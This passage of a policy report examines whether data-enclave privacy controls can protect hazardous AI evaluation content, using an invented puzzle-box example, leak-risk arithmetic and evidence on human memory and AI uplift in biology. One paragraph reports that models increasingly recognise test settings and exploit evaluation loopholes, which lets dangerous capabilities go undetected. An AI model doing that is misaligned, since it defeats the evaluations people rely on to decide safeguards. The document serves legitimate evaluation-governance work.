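# Data enclaves and hazardous knowledge in AI evaluations: which privacy controls still work

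## What data enclaves do, and which evaluation content is hazardous

A data enclave is a controlled facility, physical or remote, where approved researchers analyse confidential data that they cannot take away. Statistical agencies, health services and archives run enclaves so that economists or epidemiologists can work on records too detailed to publish. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) gives the US Census Bureau's research data centres as an example of physical enclaves, and the Australian Bureau of Statistics' DataLab, which researchers reach by logging into a secure server, as an example of a remote one. In the UK, enclaves are usually called trusted research environments.

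AI developers and government institutes now hold a different kind of confidential material. They test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and publishing the questions, answers and methods of these tests can be dangerous. People outside the developer still have good reason to want to see them. Data enclaves are an obvious design to copy, since their operators have two decades of practice in letting outsiders work with material that must not get out. How much of that practice carries over depends on what each enclave control is meant to prevent.

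### One researcher's visit

An economist who wants to know how school results relate to later earnings needs the Longitudinal Education Outcomes dataset, which is held in the Secure Research Service, the data enclave of the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS). More than 70 projects there already use it, according to *Office for National Statistics (ONS)*, a page by ADR UK, the programme that funds much of this work. ONS counted 868 active projects in the whole service in July 2026.

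She starts with an application that sets out her aims, her method and the data she wants. Staff check that it is complete and feasible, an ethics centre assesses it, the data owners decide whether to allow it, and the UK Statistics Authority accredits the project. ONS reports that in the year to September 2026 the median application took 50 working days, including the time researchers spent on their part, and the data took a median of 17 more working days to become available.

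Meanwhile, she has to be accredited herself. ONS requires a degree with a substantial share of mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative research. She takes a course called Safe Researcher Training, passes its assessment and accepts a declaration committing her to protect confidentiality. Her name then goes on a public register, and the accreditation lasts five years. If she had applied instead to SecureLab, a similar enclave at the University of Essex, she and her employer would also have had to sign a legally binding contract, according to UK Data Service's *UKDS SecureLab* (2023). UK Data Service's *Training requirements to access SecureLab* requires users who have not logged in for 30 months to take a refresher before they regain access.

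Where she may log in depends on the data. She can open some datasets only in a safe room at an ONS office or in a SafePod, a self-contained secure room usually on a university campus. She can access others from her employer's office, and some from home, provided her employer has an agreement with ONS. If a project uses several datasets, the strictest location rule applies to all of them. She may use her phone only to receive a login code, and she may not connect from abroad. ONS monitors every session.

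Once inside, she sees individual records without names or other direct identifiers, but the records are not anonymous. Ritchie and Green, in *Frameworks, principles and accreditation in modern data management*, define de-identified data as records from which somebody could reasonably work out the source if nobody regulated their use. She can run any statistics on the records and even train a machine-learning model, but she may not export the model file.

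To take anything out of the enclave, the researcher submits it as an output, which can be a table, a passage of text or a whole paper. Officers check that each output fits the project's aims and protects the confidentiality of the people in the data. ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024) describes the current system, in which she may keep a cleared output indefinitely and share it within the project's agreed scope. When the work is finished, she exports her code and the project closes. If a journal's reviewers later ask for another analysis, ONS can reopen the project with all its files intact. Material that was not cleared stays in the enclave, though she may remember some of it.

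### The Five Safes

The Five Safes framework, the usual way to describe these controls, sorts them into projects, people, settings, data and outputs. It originated in a 2003 proposal to the ONS board for a virtual centre where academics could analyse sensitive records. Green, in *Trust as foundation*, names Felix Ritchie as its original creator. According to *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023), it began with four dimensions. The US research organisation NORC adopted the four-part version for a data enclave in 2005, and American descriptions often still list four. Data was added by 2008 because ONS wanted one scheme that covered everything it released, including files that anyone could download. A New Zealand researcher suggested the name in the early 2010s.

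Each dimension comes with a question for whoever designs the access. Green and Ritchie then compare three ways of releasing a single dataset: openly on the internet, as a download under licence, and through a secure centre like the one the economist used.

| Dimension | Question | Open data | Licensed download | Secure centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | None | Some: online application | High: application with human review |
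| People | How far can one trust the users? | None | Some: licence | High: compulsory training |
| Settings | How much protection does the workplace give? | None | Some: online guidance | High: isolated environment |
| Outputs | Could the results breach confidentiality? | None | None | High: staff review every output |
| Data | Is the level of detail appropriate? | Very high: full anonymisation | High: for example, little geographical detail | Minimal: removal of direct identifiers |

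The three columns correspond to real services. UK Data Archive's *Information security* sets out open, safeguarded and controlled tiers, and the Five Safes govern the controlled one. At the open end, Bailie and Gong describe the American Community Survey's public files, in which the US Census Bureau releases a sample of 1% or 5% of the responses. The Bureau doesn't know who downloads such a file or why, so all the protection has to be in the file.

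By contrast, a secure centre leaves the data almost intact, which makes it worth the economist's months of waiting, and relies on the other four controls. Green and Ritchie call the dimensions "scales, not targets", meaning that a designer can relax one control, or even drop it, if the combination still gives enough protection. They have had to repeat the point because some organisations treat "safe" as a standard that every dimension must meet. One UK government body describes itself as "Five Safes compliant", a label Green and Ritchie call meaningless.

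Users of the framework disagree about how independent its dimensions are. OpenSAFELY's *Safe data access*, written for a platform that gives researchers access to health records, presents them as independent. Green and Ritchie reject that term because, although a designer may work on one dimension at a time and assume colleagues can bring the others up to the necessary standard, the security comes from checking all five together at the end. They add that how well a control works depends on the risk. For statistical data, the risk is disclosure of something about a data subject (the person or organisation a record describes), and every entry in the table is a setting meant to control that risk. The same settings might be too strong, too weak or irrelevant for a different risk.

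### What makes knowledge hazardous

A knowledge hazard is information that gives whoever understands it a greater ability to cause harm. The concept is narrower than that of an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause it. Bostrom's typology includes spoilers and lost trade secrets, but the part that matters for AI evaluations is information that enables someone to cause harm.

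Bostrom distinguishes two forms of hazardous information. A data hazard is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous without such detail, and sometimes it is enough to learn that something is possible. His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs.

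He also describes an attention hazard, where the information is already public and the harm comes from drawing attention to it. Somebody who wants to do damage faces a long search through possible methods, and a list of the promising ones shortens it. A question in an AI evaluation may therefore be hazardous even if it relies only on published papers, because an expert picked those papers out of thousands.

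Several parts of a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do or teach something harmful, can carry such hazards. As a harmless illustration of these parts, suppose that nobody should learn to open a certain wooden puzzle box, and that a developer wants to know whether its model could teach a beginner to open it.

- The threat model is an account of who might cause the harm, by what steps, and where they would get stuck. For the box: beginners buy one easily, manage six panels and give up at the seventh. Anyone who reads this knows where to put their effort.
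- The questions can give things away even without their answers. "The sixth panel has moved and the seventh will not. What should I try?" tells the reader the order of the panels.
- The answers and the marking guide hold the solution itself: full marks for tilting the box to the left until a pin drops.
- The transcripts record what the model wrote. Most attempts fail, but in one of them the model finds a way round the seventh panel that the people who set the test did not know about.
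- The elicitation method is the technique for drawing out the most that a model can do. The testers got nowhere until they trained the model for a day on repair manuals for wooden toys, and the same recipe may well work on other models.
- The findings say how well it went. If nine beginners in ten opened the box with the model's help, and one in ten with a search engine, then a would-be box-opener knows which tool to pick up.

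Any of these can be hazardous, though in a given test most of them may be harmless. Much of the surrounding information is almost always harmless, such as the number of questions or how many times the testers ran them.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of the problem with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, names four kinds of potentially hazardous information. The first is evaluation results, which could show that a new offensive technology works and so draw investment into weapons programmes. The paper recalls the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible, which closely matches Bostrom's idea hazard. The second is evaluation datasets, which other people could use to train their own models. The third is elicitation techniques, which could help a bad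 actor who has a similar model. The paper urges most caution where a technique took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find. The fourth is trained models that testers have deliberately made more dangerous to study them.

The reasons evaluation content is hazardous vary, which matters for access. Somebody who wants to train a model on a dataset needs the file, and an enclave is good at keeping files in. The harm from a trained model comes from running it, because a person cannot read and understand it. Results and elicitation techniques are harder to contain, since a reader can often restate them in a few sentences. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025)* makes a similar distinction. It treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest but warns that methods for eliciting more of those capabilities could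 be sensitive to share.

### Why outsiders need to see any of it

Readers can learn very little from a score alone, so the simplest policy, showing hazardous content to nobody outside the organisation that ran the test, would make results hard to interpret. If a model does badly on a set of virology questions, it may lack the knowledge, or the testers may have prompted it clumsily or left its safeguards on, so that it refused questions it could have answered. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, points out that developers' published reports often leave readers unable to tell these cases apart.

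The model may also have recognised the test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This matters because companies use such tests to decide on safeguards. Several added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons.

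Even a familiar test name can mislead. McCaslin and colleagues cite ProtocolQA, a published set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols. OpenAI made the questions open-ended when it tested its o3 model. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders could not interpret the score without knowing about the change. Often the test itself is unpublished. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's risk assessment, two of the six tests of chemical and biological knowledge are public and four are private. The developer classes two of the private tests as tests of high-risk capabilities.

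None of this requires bad faith, but developers have an interest in the result, and McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars. Their checklist covers what an outsider would need to judge a test. Some of it is safe to publish, such as the number of questions, the scoring method and the uncertainty in the results. But an attacker would also want much of what a critic needs to find a test's flaws. The parts most likely to be hazardous are the threat model, an example question with the model's response, and a sufficiently detailed description of the elicitation techniques.

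McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that party. The statement needs to cover more than the fact that a review took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this fact alone gives the public no basis for judging whether the developer dealt with the problems the reviewers found. So either someone outside the developer has to examine the material, or there has to be a way to check it without anyone reading it. In both cases, the material needs a controlled place.

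The data enclave resembles that place, but its controls address a different danger. Bailie and Gong distinguish two flows of information, one from the data to the researcher and one from the outputs to the general public. An enclave's operators give vetted researchers almost intact data and inspect the outputs that go to the public. When the hazard is knowledge, the first flow already discloses it. Anyone who has read about the seventh panel can open the box, even after their account closes.

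## Why a reader's memory matters little for privacy and much for hazardous knowledge

The economist from the Secure Research Service also leaves remembering some of what she saw. Suppose one of the thousands of de-identified records described someone from a small town with an unusual degree and a very high salary, and it reminded her of a man she knew at school. The officers who check her tables will not know this, and closing her account will not make her forget it.

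Statistical agencies have long worried about such moments, which they call spontaneous recognition. In *Spontaneous recognition*, Ritchie (2017) argued that the agencies should mostly stop worrying. His reasons explain why a data enclave can ignore what its users remember, but some of those reasons fail when the content is hazardous.

### How harm arises in each case

Ritchie defines spontaneous recognition as the accidental identification of a data subject, accurate or not, by someone who was not searching. Before it hurts anyone, the user normally has to take several steps:

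1. She sees a record.
2. She recognises somebody in it, or thinks she does.
3. She confirms the guess by checking it against other information, inside the dataset or outside it.
4. She tells someone else.

Ritchie calls the third step identity confirmation and the fourth identity assertion. A reader can skip confirmation and go straight to assertion, and even a false claim can do damage. One statistical agency had to run a substantial public relations operation after somebody wrongly claimed that a supermarket chain had used confidential census data to send mailshots.

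Remembering hazardous evaluation content can lead to harm in fewer steps than remembering personal data. A reader, meaning a person authorised to see the content in intelligible form, opens the marking guide for the puzzle box and learns that tilting the box to the left makes a pin drop. The guide was written to be understood and has already been checked, so she can follow it and has little need to confirm it. She can then use what she learned or pass it on, even years later at home, without logging in.

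Readers can pass on what they remember without malice. Ritchie describes identity assertion as a human response to an interesting finding, without any intent to reveal information. A reader of hazardous content can act on the same impulse, for instance by telling a colleague which method worked.

### Ritchie's argument

Ritchie begins from the fact that no agency can rule out recognition, because it cannot know what each user already knows. Wages normally identify someone only if they are extreme, but a researcher might connect a jump in somebody's pay with a colleague's promotion. Any file detailed enough to be useful contains such combinations, so an agency that demands proof of zero risk can refuse every request. Agencies already accept this risk when they give vetted researchers more detail than the public gets, because the extra detail makes recognition more likely.

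Recognition by itself also breaks no rule, in his view, because the researcher has lawful access to the record both before and after she recognises someone. Whether she breaks a rule depends on what she does next, and Ritchie lists four options. If she checks her guess, she almost certainly breaches the terms of access, and in many countries the law. If she mentions it to another person, she probably breaches the terms too. If she reports it to the data provider, the provider should welcome the chance to review its protections, although Ritchie has seen facilities that penalise even this. She can also do nothing. Some providers require a report, but they could hardly prove that she had recognised anyone. In an earlier conference abstract, also titled *Spontaneous recognition*, Ritchie asks how anyone could tell what a researcher is thinking, and concludes that she breaks the provider's trust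 only if she makes an unauthorised disclosure to a third party.

The harm thus requires a further act, which managers can govern. They can train users, punish those who confirm a suspicion or gossip, and encourage people to report suspicious records without fear of a penalty. In a draft script for trainers, Ritchie concedes that "we can't stop your brain making links" and then warns users never to confirm a suspicion or talk about it.

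His case study is the Community Innovation Survey, which asks businesses across the EU about their research and development. Researchers could study detailed records at a secure centre in Luxembourg run by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, or use a less detailed file without travelling there. The people who prepared that file assumed that anyone could easily recognise a business, so they altered every continuous variable in every record by micro-aggregation, which replaces a firm's own figure with an average over several firms. Researchers generally thought the result was better suited to teaching than to research.

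Reviewers commissioned by Eurostat in 2013 kept industry, employment and country of ownership in broad categories, and altered turnover only in a few extreme cases where they thought a curious researcher might try to identify the firm. Otherwise they relied on the controls on projects, people and settings, and on a reminder that guesses about a particular firm were likely to be wrong and to get the researcher into trouble. The share of altered records fell from 100% to under 1%. Regressions on the new file gave almost the same results as regressions on the detailed records in Luxembourg.

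This is good evidence that the old protection had made the data much less useful for research. The evidence that removing it was safe is more indirect. The detailed records had been available for years, and the reviewers found no sign that researchers wanted to identify companies, even in small countries where big firms stand out. That is reassuring about academics who have little to gain from identifying a company, but it is weaker evidence about people who hold something that others badly want.

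### Which premises fail for hazardous knowledge

Much of Ritchie's argument still holds. A reader who never uses or repeats what she learned does no harm, and it would be absurd for an operator to punish her for understanding a document she had permission to read. Training and agreements are still useful. But Ritchie's conclusion also depends on features of private data that hazardous knowledge lacks.

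One difference is the size of the harm. When a researcher recognises a person in the data and tells others, the victim is usually that person, one firm or a small group. A service with hundreds of projects can tolerate a small chance of this each year, and it accepts that chance whenever it admits someone to detailed records. If a reader passes on a workable route to a biological weapon, the victims can be people who appear in no dataset, and there is no obvious ceiling on their number. A probability of a leak that is acceptable for personal records can therefore be unacceptable for hazardous knowledge.

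Private data also loses most of its value when it leaves the enclave in a reader's memory. The economist wants an overall estimate and will forget nearly all of the individual records behind it. If she does remember her schoolmate's salary, few people will care, and the figure will soon be out of date. She may also be wrong about what a record describes. Ritchie imagines a researcher who finds a single entity classified as a university on an island that has one university, but the entry could be the whole university, part of it, or a branch of a mainland one. A reader of hazardous content, by contrast, remembers something that specialists selected and checked because it matters. A method such as training the model for a day on repair manuals is easy to remember and may also work on next year's models.

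The third difference is that a user of statistical records must search for a particular person before harming them, whereas the experts who wrote a hazardous test have already done the searching for its readers. This is the shortcut that Bostrom's attention hazard describes. The enclave's operator forbids searches for individuals and might see one in the session logs. But a malicious reader of a hazardous test can read the same pages in the same order as an honest reviewer, so a monitor would see nothing unusual.

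Ritchie could also cite experience, since agencies have released anonymised files for half a century. There is much less experience with hazardous evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models only since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and a leak from a reader's memory might go undetected for years.

### Readers multiplied by years

A simple calculation shows how much it matters that a reader's memory outlasts her access. Let *p* be the chance that a given reader leaks the content, deliberately or carelessly, in a given year. The chance that she does not leak it is then 1 − *p*. If *n* readers carry the knowledge for *t* years, they accumulate *n* × *t* person-years, and all of these have to pass without a leak:

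chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

Nobody has measured *p* for readers of hazardous evaluations. The middle column below uses 0.1% a year as an illustration, and the columns on either side use rates ten times lower and higher.

| Arrangement | Person-years | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 readers, risk lasts ten years | 400 | 4% | 33% | 98% |
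| 40 readers, risk ends after one year of access | 40 | 0.4% | 4% | 33% |
| 5 readers, risk lasts ten years | 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

The second row roughly describes an ordinary enclave. A researcher who loses access to the records can no longer look anyone up in them, so most of the risk ends then. The first row applies to hazardous knowledge, and at 0.1% a year the chance of a leak is about 33% instead of 4%. A designer cannot shorten a reader's memory but can admit fewer readers, and with five readers over ten years the chance falls to about 5%.

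The formula treats every person-year as independent and equally risky. Real readers differ in how likely they are to leak, and their risks are not independent because they may share an employer, an insecure computer or a grievance. If leaks tend to cluster, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives for the same average rate, but a bad year may produce several.

The rate will not stay constant either. Forgetting lowers it, and if it halved each reader's rate every two years, forty readers over ten years would give about 12%. Other changes could also raise it, because readers change jobs, fall out with employers and run short of money, and after some years nobody may be in touch with them. The ten-year horizon is also arbitrary. Some hazards expire sooner because the information becomes public, while others outlast the readers' careers.

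The comparison between the rows is more reliable than the percentages themselves, which are not forecasts. At low rates, the chance of a leak is roughly *p* multiplied by the number of person-years, so halving the number of readers roughly halves the risk, whatever *p* turns out to be.

### Some private data is memorable too

A statistician could object that the contrast is overstated, since some private records are easy to remember. Ritchie's own examples include the first female bishop in the Church of England, whom a detailed job description or a salary range might identify, and the largest firms in telecoms or aerospace. A wealthy celebrity in a small district is just as easy to identify.

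Findings can also be memorable, even when no one recognises an individual. Suppose a researcher discovers that people from one small community have an unusually high rate of a stigmatised condition. An output checker may refuse to release the table, but she still knows the result and can repeat it to others. Repeating it harms everyone in the community, including people who were never in the data. This looks much like a knowledge hazard, since she needs no further search to cause the harm.

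The objection is right that the difference is partly one of degree. The two categories also overlap because some hazardous content, such as a very long genetic sequence, is too much for most people to remember. A designer should therefore ask how many people the remembered content could hurt and how much work it would save someone who wanted to hurt them, neither of which can be determined from the dataset's label.

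Even so, the operators of a statistical enclave can blur memorable records, a remedy that often fails for hazardous content. Eurostat's reviewers could blur the turnover of a few conspicuous firms and leave the regressions almost unchanged, because researchers wanted the general pattern and didn't need those firms' exact figures. But a reviewer who has to judge whether the marking guide for the puzzle box is correct needs to see the sentence about tilting it, which is also what makes the guide dangerous to remember.

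### Whether reading is enough without hands-on skill

A more serious objection is that written knowledge may be little use to someone who lacks practical skill. Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) made this case in *Restricted science* during the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu papers. They argued that scientific articles leave out much of what makes an experiment work, and that much of what is missing is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and struggle to put into words.

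Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye draw some of their evidence from interviews at the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics laboratory. In their published account of a landmark experiment, researchers there devoted two sentences to a problem they had been unable to solve for two years. Later, one of them sat beside the colleague who had mastered the technique, used the same reagents and copied her movements as closely as he could. He got 20 successful results to her 2,000. They also cite a virologist who, after six years in a New York laboratory, could not repeat his work at home in Belgium.

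If they are right, many leaks would lead to nothing. Suppose only one leak in twenty reached somebody able to use it. The rate of usable leaks would then be 0.005% per person-year, and forty readers over ten years would have about a 2% chance of producing one, instead of 33%. Recent trials of AI help for novices give some idea of what share of leaks would reach such a person.

The largest laboratory trial is weaker evidence for a big discount than it first appears. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025. Their training covered only safety and how to use AI. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with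 6.6% of the others, a difference well within chance. So few people finished that the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the odds. The AI group got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a pooled analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range ran from a slight disadvantage to a factor of 2.6.

The trial does not show whether people failed because they lacked skill or because they lacked correct information. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Only 12 of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded at one task, but only 29 had used a workable combination of materials and method in their final attempt, and the models had often given wrong advice. The success rate at the hands-on step may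 therefore have been as high as 41%. This is an upper estimate, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable.

For restricted access, that reanalysis matters more than the headline result. A correct marking guide would have supplied what many unsuccessful novices lacked. Neither group in the trial received verified instructions, so the low completion rates are weak evidence of how much a leaked answer would help. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

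Other laboratory evidence is thin. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common procedure. Three of the five with AI and one of the five without completed it on the first attempt. That is too few people to show whether AI helped, and an expert assisted participants who got stuck. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success in the one task where they looked for it. AISI's summary gives too little detail to show why the two findings differ.

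Trials that assess only written plans mostly find larger effects. In AISI's tests, non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on computer-based tasks, and that they outperformed experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. By contrast, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection concludes from a small planning trial that neither of the two models it compared gave novices material help. One participant's result was very different from the rest, and Reflection did not test the plans in a laboratory.

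Specialists still disagree about how much a lack of tacit knowledge hinders non-experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as a significant barrier but also reports an analysis that considers the barrier overstated. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, suggest that the two sides are talking about different skills. A novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. If so, examples like the Venter Institute's, where scientists were attempting something nobody had done before, overstate the barrier for someone following an established method.

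The trials also recruited novices, whereas most readers of a hazardous evaluation will be more skilled. An organisation that wants a virology test judged competently asks virologists, and the knowledge is supposed to be harmless only to people without their skills. Lack of skill limits what the people they might tell could do, but it hardly limits the readers themselves. The barrier is lower still for attacks on computer networks, which don't require a laboratory, and software can supply part of the skill. In 2025, AISI tested the first model able to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of human experience.

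The need for practical skill therefore justifies a somewhat lower estimate of the risk from what readers remember, with a larger reduction for a novel laboratory technique than for a software exploit. But a designer who admits more readers on this basis is assuming that the reduction will hold for as long as they remember the material, and AI models are getting better at giving novices the help they lacked in 2025.

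## Deciding whether the hazard can leave in someone's head

Anyone who holds hazardous evaluation content should sort it before deciding who may see it. Five readers are safer than forty, but they will also find fewer mistakes, and some parts of an evaluation are harmless to remember. Four questions help to separate those parts from the rest:

1. How much must a person remember for it to be useful?
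2. Does it add to what is already public or obtainable from current AI models?
3. Who could act on it?
4. How long will it stay dangerous?

Take an invented package. The developer that tested its model on the puzzle box wants outsiders to check the work, and it has gathered seven things:

- 200 four-option questions on how such boxes work in general, all answerable from published repair manuals
- 100 short-answer questions on the seventh panel, written by experts
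- an answer key, with a letter for each four-option question and a sentence for each short-answer one
- 5,000 transcripts of the model's attempts, nearly all of them failures
- a one-page elicitation method, whose core is the day of training on toy-repair manuals
- a table of two million laboratory measurements of how far each panel moves at different forces and angles
- one headline finding: nine beginners in ten opened the box with the model's help, against one in ten with a search engine

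### How much a reader can remember

In 1986 Thomas Landauer estimated how fast people store information that they can use later. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. He used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music or nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so even a vague memory would help. He often had scores from people who had never seen the material, so he could correct for lucky guesses. He converted what people had retained into bits (one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options) and divided by the time they had spent studying. The result was close to two bits a second for every kind of material.

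An eight-hour session has 28,800 seconds, so at two bits per second a reader would leave with about 57,600 bits, or 7 kilobytes. Comparing that with the package requires knowing how much information each part contains. English is so predictable that a character carries only about one bit, so a five-letter word carries about five. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses the same figure of one bit per character in its review of human information rates. The lengths in this table are assumptions.

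| Part | Assumed length | Information | Time to memorise at 2 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline finding | 25 words | 125 bits | 1 minute |
| Key: letters | 200 choices among four | 400 bits | 3 minutes |
| Elicitation method | 500 words | 2,500 bits | 21 minutes |
| Key: short answers | 100 × 10 words | 5,000 bits | 42 minutes |
| Short-answer questions | 100 × 40 words | 20,000 bits | 3 hours |
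| Four-option questions | 200 × 80 words | 80,000 bits | 11 hours |
| Measurements | 2 million three-digit numbers | 20 million bits | 347 eight-hour days |
| Transcripts | 5,000 × 1,000 words | 25 million bits | 434 eight-hour days |

By this estimate, a reader could learn the finding, the method and the whole answer key in little more than an hour, but only 0.3% of the measurements in a full day.

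Merkle thinks the estimate of two bits a second is probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude, so a visitor might remember anything from under one kilobyte to about 70 from a day. The estimate also leaves out physical skills such as riding a bicycle, so it doesn't cover what a visitor would learn by practising in a laboratory. *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988) responded to the estimate, and Landauer limited the claim in the title of his reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

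A later experiment gave nearly the same rate. Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, showed people 2,500 pictures of objects over five and a half hours, then asked them to pick the picture they had seen from each of a series of pairs. They were right 87% of the time even when both pictures showed the same object in different positions. Using an extended version of Landauer's model, the researchers put this at 17.8 bits a picture, or about 2.2 bits a second. But they warn that these bits measure how many items people can tell apart, regardless of what the items contain. The model gives the same number of bits per item for 100 landscapes as for 100 coloured letters, if people remember the same share of each. Someone who recognises a page may still be unable to write it out, and a leak usually requires writing it out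 or explaining it. So 7 kilobytes is probably too high an estimate of what an ordinary reader could leak.

A reader who came to steal data would try harder to memorise it. Zheng and Meister estimate that people can perceive and memorise at most about 10 bits a second, or 36 kilobytes in eight hours. The record for memorising binary digits is 1,467 in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second. The 2018 record for a shuffled pack of cards corresponds to about 18 bits a second, but only for 13 seconds. Zheng and Meister consider the evidence for photographic memory weak. The most striking report, from 1970, described one person whose performance would have required 100 bits a second, and no supporting studies followed. Even that person would have needed seven eight-hour days to memorise the table of measurements. Repeated visits matter more than talent, since a reader can write down each evening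 what she memorised that day. At Landauer's rate, twenty visits would give her about 6% of the table.

After months, people remember mostly the gist. In one experiment in *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall* (Sacripante, Logie and colleagues, 2022), 87 young adults heard two very short stories and retold them immediately and again a month later. Their recall fell from 9.9 to 5.6 of the 12 main events, and from 7.0 to 1.6 of the 12 minor details. Another group, who also retold the stories after three days, still recalled 8.1 events and 3.1 details after a month. Reviewers discuss what they read, write it up and answer questions about it, which will strengthen their memory of it. They will probably also remember more than people who heard a trivial story once. However, some participants recalled events that were not in the stories, and nearly all of these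 errors concerned main events, so a reviewer who half-remembers a method may get it wrong without noticing.

All this suggests that the size of the smallest piece that is useful on its own is a better measure than the size of the file. The elicitation method fills a page, but "train it on toy-repair manuals" is enough for anyone who knows how to train a model. The transcripts would take more than a year to memorise, but a thief needs only the one in which the model found a new way round the seventh panel. Bostrom's idea hazard is the extreme case, because the news that something works at all can amount to a single bit. By contrast, the 200 letters in the answer key take three minutes to learn but are worthless without the questions.

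By this test, the measurements seem safe if the reader can only look at them, because no single number is enough to open the box. If she can also run statistics on them, she may find that the pin always drops at an angle of twelve degrees, which is easy to remember. The holder of a large dataset therefore has to consider what someone could compute from it as well as what they could memorise.

### What a leak would add, to whom and for how long

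A fact that anyone can look up cannot leak in any important sense, so limiting its readers is wasteful. To check whether a fact is that easy to find, someone who has not seen the package should spend a day looking for it with a search engine and the best available models. Where possible, the checker should run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on a disconnected computer, because a question typed into a public chatbot goes to another company.

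Refusals by the leading chatbots are weak evidence that content is hard to obtain. For *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio put hazardous and harmless biology prompts to 52 models. The most cautious models refused almost all the hazardous prompts, but even the best-scoring open-weight model refused fewer than half. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones in capability. Safeguards also changed during the study. Over three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts rose by almost 30%, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became more permissive. A holder who decides that content is "already available from models" should record which models and when.

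SecureBio recorded whether models refused but has yet to grade the quality of their answers, so there is still good reason to protect an answer key even when models will talk freely about its subject. Suppose a model answers 80 of the developer's 100 short-answer questions correctly. Its user does not know which 20 answers are wrong, but could find out from the key. Wrong advice of this kind was part of what held novices back in the largest laboratory trial. The experts' choice of questions can also reveal which facts are important, which is an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The useful comparison is therefore between the leaked item and what an outsider could obtain, recognise as important and trust.

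The skill and equipment needed to act on the content differ between parts of the same package. Anybody who can open an app could use the headline finding. Only people who can train a model could use the elicitation method, but one of them could share the result with everybody else, so the risk is not always low just because few people can use the method themselves.

A group can have the motive for an attack and access to published knowledge but lack the ability to carry it out. According to Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, al-Qaeda's deputy leader began an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. The group set up a rudimentary laboratory and started to grow the bacteria, but never achieved the large-scale release it planned. Atanda and colleagues present the case as a warning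 about open publication, and it does show that such groups read journals, although reading them was not enough for this group to succeed.

The last question is how long the knowledge stays useful to someone who wants to misuse it. A weakness in a model's safeguards stops being useful once the developer fixes it, if the model runs on the developer's own computers. The fix doesn't change existing copies of an open-weight model. The headline finding loses its value to a would-be box-opener once several other models can do the same, though the world is no safer by then. Facts about the physical world stay useful longest. Tilting the box to the left will work for as long as people own boxes of that design.

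A developer can publish a restricted part as soon as it finds the part harmless, but it cannot undo showing a dangerous part to forty people. When the developer is unsure how to sort a part, it makes sense to start with few readers and set a date to review the decision.

### Sorting the invented package

Depending on the answers, the developer can publish a part, let many approved readers look at it without taking a copy, or limit it to a few readers. An ordinary data enclave provides the second option.

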